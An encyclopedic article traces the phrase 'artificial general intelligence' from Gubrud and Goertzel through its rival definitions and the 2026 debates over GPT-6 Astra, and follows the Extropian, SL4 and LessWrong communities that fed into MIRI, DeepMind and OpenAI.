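# Artificial General Intelligence as a Public Idea: Its Spread, Its Uses and the Charge That It Distracts

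## What the phrase means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does only one job. The phrase started with a handful of researchers around 2000. Leading AI companies have since made AGI their declared aim, and governments and newspapers have taken up the subject. Musser credits the idea with steering trillions of dollars in investment (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, 2026). Proponents think AGI should be a central concern, because they want it, fear it, or both. Critics reply that much of the talk is hype, and some add that it draws attention, money and law away from the harm that AI already does.

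Nobody has settled what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The phrase was already vague before these claims. At least two people came up with it independently, for different purposes, and the man who spread it had doubts about all three of its words.

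### The aim before the name

The ambition is much older than the phrase. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal dated 31 August 1955, for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that one could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Their goals, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), included getting computers to use language, form concepts with networks of artificial neurons, improve themselves and think creatively. The proposers did not explain what intelligence is. Alan Turing had been just as bold in 1950, when he expected a machine to think as well as a person by 2000 and estimated that sixty programmers could do the work in fifty years.

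The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reads the Dartmouth proposal less charitably. On her account, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a single label for a set of unrelated problems, one that would appeal to a funder and distance them from cybernetics, the rival study of control and feedback led by Norbert Wiener. Some workshop participants would have preferred the duller "complex information processing". Both readings can be true, since a label can help win a grant and still describe what the applicants want to do.

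The work that followed was much narrower because, Brooks explains, early computers could hardly sense or act. To get one picture into a machine in the early 1960s, a researcher had to take a photograph on film, print it, fix the print to a rotating drum and read off the brightness point by point. So researchers picked problems that could go in and out through a keyboard, such as board games, algebra and proofs in logic. Later they moved to the "blocks world", a simulated scene of toy blocks in which a program could plan or answer questions without needing vision. According to Brooks, nobody studied blocks for their own sake, and researchers used them to practise on problems they could handle.

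But the practice problems, including planning, computer vision, speech, expert systems and dozens of others, became specialities with their own methods and, in many cases, their own journals and conferences. In 1970 Minsky was still predicting that a machine would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. IBM's Deep Blue, which made headlines in 1997 by beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, could only play chess.

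### A warning about an arms race

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, a hoped-for technology in which machines would build things molecule by molecule and could also copy themselves. Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, wanted to know how such machines would affect the balance of power between states.

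The argument is roughly that the supply of people limited how fast a country could arm during the Cold War. People get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to take part. A machine that could replace the human brain at every stage would remove that limit, and a government could start its whole apparatus of production and war without delay or resistance. If the factories could also copy themselves, output would keep doubling, and each doubling that a country missed would leave it with about half its rival's forces. Every side would therefore feel pressure to start first.

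Gubrud called this general replacement for the brain "advanced artificial general intelligence". The full paper defines it as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. Such systems might run a mine or plan a battle. They did not have to work like a brain or be conscious.

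The phrase first appeared in a warning by Gubrud, so the fears associated with it were not added later by companies with something to sell. But the warning had little to do with how the phrase spread, since the people who made it popular had not read Gubrud.

### A title for a book

In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a collection on approaches to broadly capable AI, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which could imply that other AI was not real. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls knowing that the title was too controversial and emailing friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other options less. He gives 2005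 as the year Springer published the book, but citations usually give 2007. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to him only a few years after the search for a title.

Two labels were already in use when "artificial general intelligence" was coined. One was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for more or less the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to it. The first was that the opposite of strong is weak, which seemed a needlessly insulting word for existing systems when Deep Blue, for one, was strong at chess. Kurzweil avoided this problem by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but they thought that clumsy.

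The more serious objection to the term "strong AI" was that philosophers already used it. John Searle introduced it in 1980 to name a thesis he rejected, that a computer running the right program would have a mind. Goertzel describes it slightly differently, as the hypothesis that we should attribute a mind to any intelligent system that behaves as if it had one. Both versions concern whether there is a mind behind the behaviour. Calling a machine "strong AI" therefore raises a question that someone who wants it to do a chemist's job can leave open, as Gubrud did when he set consciousness aside.

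"Human-level AI" avoids the philosophy, but it refers to a level of ability, and the new group cared about breadth. Deep Blue was already above the human level, but only at chess. The group also expected machines to go beyond the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, though he was talking more about that expectation than about the label. Gubrud had given a reason to think that a machine that matched human intelligence would probably exceed it. A computer that reasoned as well as a person would also work without tiring, do fast arithmetic and have instant access to databases, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education.

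Goertzel made a modest case for "artificial general intelligence", the phrase that won out. He argued that it connects with "AI", a term people knew, and with the "g factor", the single quantity that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, is among those who dispute that any such quantity exists. Goertzel conceded that "artificial" makes the thing sound like a mere tool, that no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. Legg and Marcus Hutter had by then collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

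Not everyone in the field welcomed the new phrase. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes it in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after the fixation on single games. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that separated colleagues doing serious work from those wasting their time. Brooks objects that general intelligence had always been the goal, so a small group with a new name misled the press into thinking that a new push had begun. He seems right about the press, but his claim that *all* AI researchers were ultimately after general intelligence is harder to believe. His own history of specialities breaking away partly explains why a few people felt they needed a word for a goal the others had stopped mentioning.

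### Three ways to define it

Gubrud's definition combined a machine's mental abilities, the work it can take over, and how it acquires knowledge. Most later definitions use only one of these, so a machine could meet one definition but not another.

The most common approach defines AGI by **cognitive ability**. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind (now part of Google), says an AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (Science Friday, *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?*, 2025). The word "cognitive" excludes physical tasks, which earlier descriptions had included. Minsky's machine was supposed to grease a car, and a later test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots kept struggling with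 laundry and doorknobs, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. They narrowed to mental tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which brought AGI closer without any improvement in the machines.

This sort of definition also leaves open which humans to compare with and how many tasks are enough. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems separately by breadth and by skill, which helps, but they did not specify the tasks either.

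The best-known definition by **economic output** is OpenAI's. Its Charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Hassabis's version because the systems must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without much supervision. It is also looser, because "most" allows a system to fail at a large minority of jobs. OpenAI does not explain in the Charter whether to count jobs, hours or wages, or how to treat manual labour. If plumbing and nursing count, a system that can work only through a computer would have a much harder time qualifying.

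The economic definition has the advantage that one can, in principle, check it by looking at who does the work. Even this check is awkward, because when machines do a task cheaply, its price tends to fall, and the work then looks less valuable than it did when people were paid for it.

OpenAI attached to this wording a promise to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise depends on the definition of AGI, which has changed. The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), was already describing the Charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people, which is a cognitive definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* similarly defines AGI as "AI systems that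 are generally smarter than humans". In *Our principles* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission without defining AGI. The abbreviation appears twelve times in the Charter and twice in the principles, and heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), also interpreted the new text as putting less weight on AGI.

A last group of definitions is based on **the ability to learn new skills**. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this by placing a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without written instructions. The system has to work out the goal, how the environment behaves and what to do. This approach is motivated by doubts about ordinary exams. A model may pass the bar exam because its training data contained many similar questions, in which case, Mitchell warns, its score is poor evidence of how it would perform in a job. Joscha Bach, another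 early advocate of AGI, also considers how efficiently a system learns. He argues that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn better from it, whereas today's models take in most of the internet.

People who take novelty seriously still disagree about whether AGI exists. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued that it had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Bach thinks that even the much more capable models of 2026 do not yet qualify as "general".

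### Some neighbouring terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. For Goertzel's circle, it would come after AGI. Current usage blurs the two, and Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or a soul. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, uses "superintelligence", "AGI" and "strong AI" as synonyms, which drops most of the distinctions Goertzel was trying to draw.

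American officials have since broadened the word much further. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some agencies still use "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The term "super intelligence" may therefore refer to a chatbot in a US government document written after that date.

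*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A war that killed millions would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. Gubrud's arms race would be one if it ended in extinction, even with every weapon under human control.

*Current harms* are the damage that deployed AI already does, including biased decisions about loans or policing, fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and lost work. The dangers of AGI lie in the future, but the same technology can be relevant to both. A scammer can use a general-purpose model, meaning one that handles many tasks nobody built it for separately, to write emails today, and a forecaster can cite the same model as evidence in a forecast about extinction.

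## The contrast with narrow AI

People often explain the "general" in AGI by pointing to a system that lacks it. Deep Blue excelled at chess but, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), it could not even play checkers. The engineers' association IEEE uses the same contrast in its definition. According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a narrow system does well at a task such as translation or predicting the structure of proteins but cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks, while an AGI could.

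The argument is easy to make. One takes a task the machine does superbly, finds another it can't do, and calls the difference generality. Proponents use it to show how much work remains, and critics use it to play down a headline. It can also be stretched to cover more capable machines. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, overtook the leading chess engine after four hours of training and then, given the rules of Go, taught itself to play that better than anyone. So it could take up another board game, which is roughly what Deep Blue couldn't do. A University of Notre Dame lecture that describes these feats still calls AlphaZero's intelligence limited, because there are other things it cannot work out how to do.

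Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday that humans don't really have general intelligence, only specific kinds that suit the environments we live in. If she is right, "general" can't mean "able to do anything". In practice it means something like "able to do about as wide a range of things as people can", and the contrast with narrow AI is not much use until somebody decides how wide a range is enough and how well the machine has to perform.

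### Breadth and skill

Talk of narrow AI often merges the question of how many things a system can do with the question of how well it does them. Saying that a machine "isn't as capable as a person" might mean that it does one thing brilliantly or that it does everything badly. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", gave each question its own axis.

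Their axis for breadth has only two values. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The axis for skill has six levels:

- Level 0, No AI
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile
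- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill being tested, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* tasks, though it may do much better on some.

Here are four systems on both axes. Morris and colleagues supplied the first three levels. The last is an estimate.

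| System | Breadth | Skill | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Better than any person | 0, narrow |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Chess | Better than any person | 5, narrow |
| Early chatbot (ChatGPT in 2023) | Most tasks that involve text | Roughly an unskilled person's on most tasks, better on a few | 1, general ("Emerging AGI") |
| 2026 frontier model (GPT-6 Astra) | Text, images, software, operating a computer, unfamiliar games | Far above most people's on some tasks, unclear on others | Probably 2 or higher, general |

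Musser uses the calculator as his example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. By the percentile rule it belongs at Level 5 with Stockfish, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't count it as AI. They can't exclude it just because it follows rules that people wrote, since SHRDLU, a blocks-world program from around 1970, did too, and they count that as AI, at Level 1. So the bottom of the skill axis depends on what deserves to be called AI, which is a different question from skill.

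The frontier model is also hard to place because the levels require a comparison with skilled people, which most of its listed results don't provide. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Astra is much stronger, and the AGI Society lists results for it in science, software engineering, computer use and professional work. Most of those results give the share of problems Astra solved, and a score of 60% might be better or worse than a typical professional's. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark that would settle this, and they declined to say what proportion of tasks a system must pass.

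A single level also hides how uneven a model's abilities can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it still did badly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), much of the trouble came from the official test software, which did not let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With that fixed, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

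### One training task, many abilities

Language models don't fit the contrast well, because generating text covers work as varied as translating, drafting contracts and writing computer programs. They are as specialised as a chess engine if described by the single task developers first train them on, which is predicting the next word in a passage. EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, an encyclopedia article, also lists "generating text" beside playing chess as an example of a specific task.

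In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their case on the difference between narrow and general AI. They consider a system narrow if its engineers chose its tasks in advance. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and SYSTRAN only translated. On this view, even a model trained on many tasks at once is narrow, because it is limited to the tasks its engineers chose.

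A language model can perform tasks outside a fixed list. A user describes a new task in the prompt, or gives a few worked examples, and the model performs it without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as *love* and *hate*. They also cite the range of topics, tasks, languages and media that the models can handle, but their argument rests mainly on in-context learning, because it lets a model go beyond what was in its training data to whatever a user can describe.

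Agüera y Arcas told Musser that practice at predicting words has this effect because nobody can predict text well with grammar alone. A model will do better at continuing a sentence about ice left in the sun if it has learned something about ice. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, the two can be separate. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. His claim is therefore about these particular machines and needn't hold for minds in general.

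Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 invented citations and court cases, repeated biases and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models to ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but which we still recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, built in 1945. The analogy works better for breadth than for skill, because a machine that could run any program but often returned wrong answers, with no sign of error, would be general but not very useful.

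Morris and colleagues objected, roughly, that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough at those tasks for its generality to count for much. Yet they too classed the 2023 chatbots as general, in a category with "AGI" in its name. The two camps agreed that the chatbots were broad but disagreed about whether breadth alone is enough to call a system AGI.

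Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed competence at nearly any *information* task that humans can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and that performance can be measured. This excludes physical work such as plumbing, as well as a good deal of office work in which nobody can say exactly what success would look like.

### Checking what is supposed to be missing

Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel deny that today's models have general intelligence. Bach says they learn inefficiently, and Goertzel says they lack a creative spark. Both spoke to Musser in September 2026, so they were discussing recent models rather than the chatbots of 2023.

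Inefficient learning could mean that a model needs too much experience with anything new, reads too much in training, or uses too much computing power. The evidence on new experience has turned against Bach. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the organisation's benchmark, which puts a player into an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as its baseline. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The staff had expected this sort of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. However, Astra had OpenAI's own software to preserve its reasoning between moves, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

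On reading and computing power, Bach's point stands. The run through ARC Prize's semi-private set of games cost about $17,000. ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of energy in a 90-minute session of roughly nine games, though this leaves out the $115 that players received for their time. More compact systems exist. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on an earlier test of novel visual puzzles with open-source programs that run offline, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. But the teams were competing on that test, and solving its puzzles is no evidence that their programs could draft a contract.

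A related complaint is that the models don't keep what they learn. IEEE lists continual learning, persistent memory and causal reasoning among the abilities that people most often say larger models alone won't provide. Developers set a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, during training and normally freeze them before release. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) explains that anything a user teaches such a model goes into the prompt, and the model loses it when the request ends. The paper proposes a second, smaller network that would turn this information into adjustments to the weights during a conversation.

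In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) went further and had a model edit its own weights. Liu gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights and its graded answers. The model diagnosed a failure, changed the weights responsible, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen. In another experiment, its accuracy rose over eight sessions in a row. Within one family of models, only the largest could do this, while smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves. So language models don't have to be frozen, although companies usually deploy them that way. Still, a gain of 6.6 points is far less than what an employee learns in the first year of a job.

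Creativity is harder to check because nobody has agreed on a measure of it. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) traced many of the practical weaknesses of language models to things missing from their basic design, and argued that incremental improvement would not fix them. Three years later he told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own. That may be a fair report of how he uses it, but it is hard to sustain as a verdict on the AI of 2026. Sol had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI has also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says an unreleased model produced the proof and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly adds that one system's achievements are no evidence of what another can do, but Goertzel's doubt is about current models in general.

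In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus attributed earlier, smaller results of this kind to models rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques, and said that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. The point about obscurity does not apply to Navier–Stokes, which is well known. The models may still be recombining existing techniques, but many good mathematicians do the same, and a critic who relies on this point should say what a machine would have to produce instead.

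Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist among the three, has since made a narrower objection that is easier to test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) grants that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had urged on the field for nearly a decade. He doubts that the ability is robust and expects the model to do best where someone can check the answer. Mathematics and puzzle games fit that description, but success at them shows little about whether a model can write a good novel or choose a promising line of research. Goertzel's doubt is still reasonable for those tasks.

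### Moving the boundary, in both directions

There is an old grievance among AI researchers, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky record: as soon as they work out how to make a machine do something, people stop regarding it as intelligent. Chess is the standard example. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose view appears in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, thinks that we do this to preserve humanity's distinction. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, by convincing judges in typed conversation that it was human, the news hardly registered. A commenter on Slashdot complained that AGI "used to be defined as" passing that test, and wanted to know what the new one was, given that a below-average human would have to pass it. (Gubrud's definition never mentioned the Turing test, but the question is a good one.)

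People can drop a test in good faith, however. A person who plays chess well can usually also hold a conversation and learn a new job, so chess looked like a reasonable sign of intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without those other abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig share Mitchell's distrust of professional exams as a test for models, and they accept that people should amend a test that proves insufficient. But they reject the demand that an AGI must work in a certain way, such as by manipulating explicit symbols, regardless of what it can do.

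Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that how a system works matters, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Experimenters in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly. Similarly, language models often matched human ratings of how reliable a news source was, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin and the human raters held back. The objection is a good one when it predicts a failure that anyone can look for, as it did with the news sources, but otherwise it is only a preference about how a system should work.

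The opposite habit is to stretch "general" to fit whatever product is being sold. *AGI Progress Report*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes IBM's promotion of Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a system for "all sorts of applications in the world". Morris and colleagues class Watson as narrow. Such stretching is harder to identify with language models, because their abilities really are broad. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, writing that "The evidence is clear". Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse them of weakening the term's meaning from robust competence in unfamiliar situations to good scores on many benchmarks, or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

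They have a point about benchmarks, especially when developers train on material that resembles the tests. But their history is oversimplified. The first definition of AGI, Gubrud's, was partly about which industrial and military jobs a machine could take over, so it is closer to the economic version they call a redefinition than to the one they want to restore.

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode about Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, called the essay's claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". The obvious remedy is to set the criteria before the next model comes out, and Marcus has tried to do this. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and said that completing eight of them would be strong evidence that a system is general.

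## The online communities that spread the idea

Most of the people who took AGI from the fringe to the large laboratories met through mailing lists, blogs and small conferences. There weren't many of them, and the same names recur for twenty-five years, so the idea's route is fairly easy to follow. For the same reason, it is easy to give a few forums too much credit or blame for what came later.

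### From the Extropians to SL4

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In the 1990s, their mailing list hosted lively discussions of spectacular machines, the remote future and anarcho-capitalist ethics. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* draws on an archive of 256,000 messages from twenty years. Members also discussed the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines leave people far behind. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge had introduced the idea in the 1980s.

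In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, announced a smaller mailing list for people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". Members of the Extropians list had complained that it had too little discussion of what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were bad. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore proposed to approve every member personally and to ban debate about ethics or about whether a given future was desirable. He would also relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because Singularitarians had more brains than money. The enthusiasts would learn pragmatism from the millionaires and pass on some of their own dedication.

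Yudkowsky now wants an international ban on building AGI, but in 1999 he presented smarter-than-human machines only as a promise, on a list whose rules barred discussion of whether they were a good idea.

Yudkowsky started the SL4 mailing list in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how much future technology a person can hear about and still think clearly. According to a member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, AGI was the big topic on the list, and people argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and the memoirist eventually agreed, though others never did. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

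The memoir names Ben Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the prominent figures of the time, but the memoirist isn't sure who was on which list. The lists shared many members. SL4's chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, and SL4 told visitors to expect "considerable overlap" between the two rooms, though the organisations were not affiliated. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email from June 2006, the researcher Bill Hibbard (2006) argued with Yudkowsky about whether training an AI by examples and rewards has a general flaw. He sent it to SL4, the Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association and Goertzel's AGI list at once.

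### Goertzel's research programme

Members of Goertzel's mailing list treated AGI as something to build. In the extracts in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, they discussed AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI has to try every possible program to find the best one, so it is far too slow to run. One member thought this problem was less serious than it looked and expected human-level AGI to be feasible on silicon. In another post, a member tried to list all the "serious AGI projects" on the planet.

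Goertzel also helped set up an annual AGI conference in 2008, often timed to coincide with a large mainstream meeting. In Will Douglas Heaven's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article, Goertzel gives the conference much of the credit for the phrase's survival. He thinks the phrase might "have just come and gone" with only the book, but the conference brought in more students each year.

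Even at the 2009 AGI conference, people raised the question of danger. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a survey of participants that included questions about when machines would reach various milestones and how likely harm would be if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company.

### The Singularity Institute and its donors

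Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000 to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In 2007 the institute changed its mission to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel became its director of research. He was very keen to build AGI, and for about three years he worked at the small charity alongside Yudkowsky, who was very worried about it.

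The investor Peter Thiel listened to both Goertzel and Yudkowsky. Goertzel did some work for Thiel's hedge fund in the years before the AGI book came out, and remembers spending a day at a San Francisco hotel "trying to drum AGI into his head". But Thiel, Goertzel told MIT Technology Review, "was also hearing from Eliezer how AGI is going to kill everybody". Timelines records that Thiel matched $100,000 of donations to the institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers in February 2006. The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University that May.

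The partnership with Goertzel ended in 2010. Followers of the institute had left hostile comments on a post about his own AI project. That October, while still an adviser to the institute, he replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He rejected the idea that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out humanity.

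By its own account, the institute put more effort into people than into technical work on AI. In notes of a meeting published by GiveWell (2011), a group that evaluates charities, the staff listed "evangelism" among their activities, by which they meant getting more people interested so that the institute could one day assemble a team to build a friendly AI. The sums were small, with Yudkowsky earning about $80,000 a year and the visiting fellows programme costing about $15,000 a month. Two years later a member of staff told Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, that strategy, community-building and training in rationality had kept the institute busy for most of its history.

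The institute's advocacy persuaded at least one rich man, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told GiveWell (2011) that he knew little of the institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, and it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the phone call that began this exchange.

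### LessWrong

In 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. He wrote it as blog posts instead, at first on Overcoming Bias, which Hanson had started in 2006. The two also had a long debate there about whether a self-improving AI would suddenly become much more capable. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog about probability, mental biases and how to reason better.

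The Singularity Institute was open about its ties to LessWrong, though the site's subject matter did not make the link with AI obvious. It called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a post on LessWrong, offered applicants for the summer of 2010 free flights, room and board, and a part in "the world's most important task". Several of the institute's larger donors first encountered it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began publishing that year.

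LessWrong also attracted people who already had some other unusual interest. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, the founder of a philosophical mailing list recommended the new site to the list's readers and said that many people from the institute had been following the list for years. The site reached charity evaluators too. In June 2010 GiveWell's readers kept asking for its opinion of the institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) acknowledges that its writer knew about the issue only from the two blogs and from talking to the institute's president. Two years later, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell decided not to recommend the institute and published his reasons on LessWrong.

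### DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase to Goertzel, moved in the same circles. At Halloween 2009 he gave a talk on machine superintelligence to fifty people at a transhumanist meeting in London. The last of his 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, Wood (2009) thought that slide deserved a lot of attention.

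Less than a year later, Legg was raising money for DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a nervous Hassabis speaking about different approaches to building AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel, who invested.

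That account is second-hand, and stories of this kind are often embellished as they are retold. The LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* implied that both men had funded the company from the start. Tallinn corrected this in the comments, explaining that he skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, but by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The forums seem to have mattered most at the beginning, when few other investors would have listened. Legg remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences in 2010.

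OpenAI's link to these communities is mainly through what its founders had read. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which in Goertzel's view took Yudkowsky's concepts and "wrapped them up in a very acceptable way". Goertzel himself was not a convert, and Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments at length. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also made an argument that members of SL4 had been debating, that a superhuman machine needn't hate us to wipe us out. It might have a use for the resources we need, and destroy us much as we wash bacteria off our hands, without ill will.

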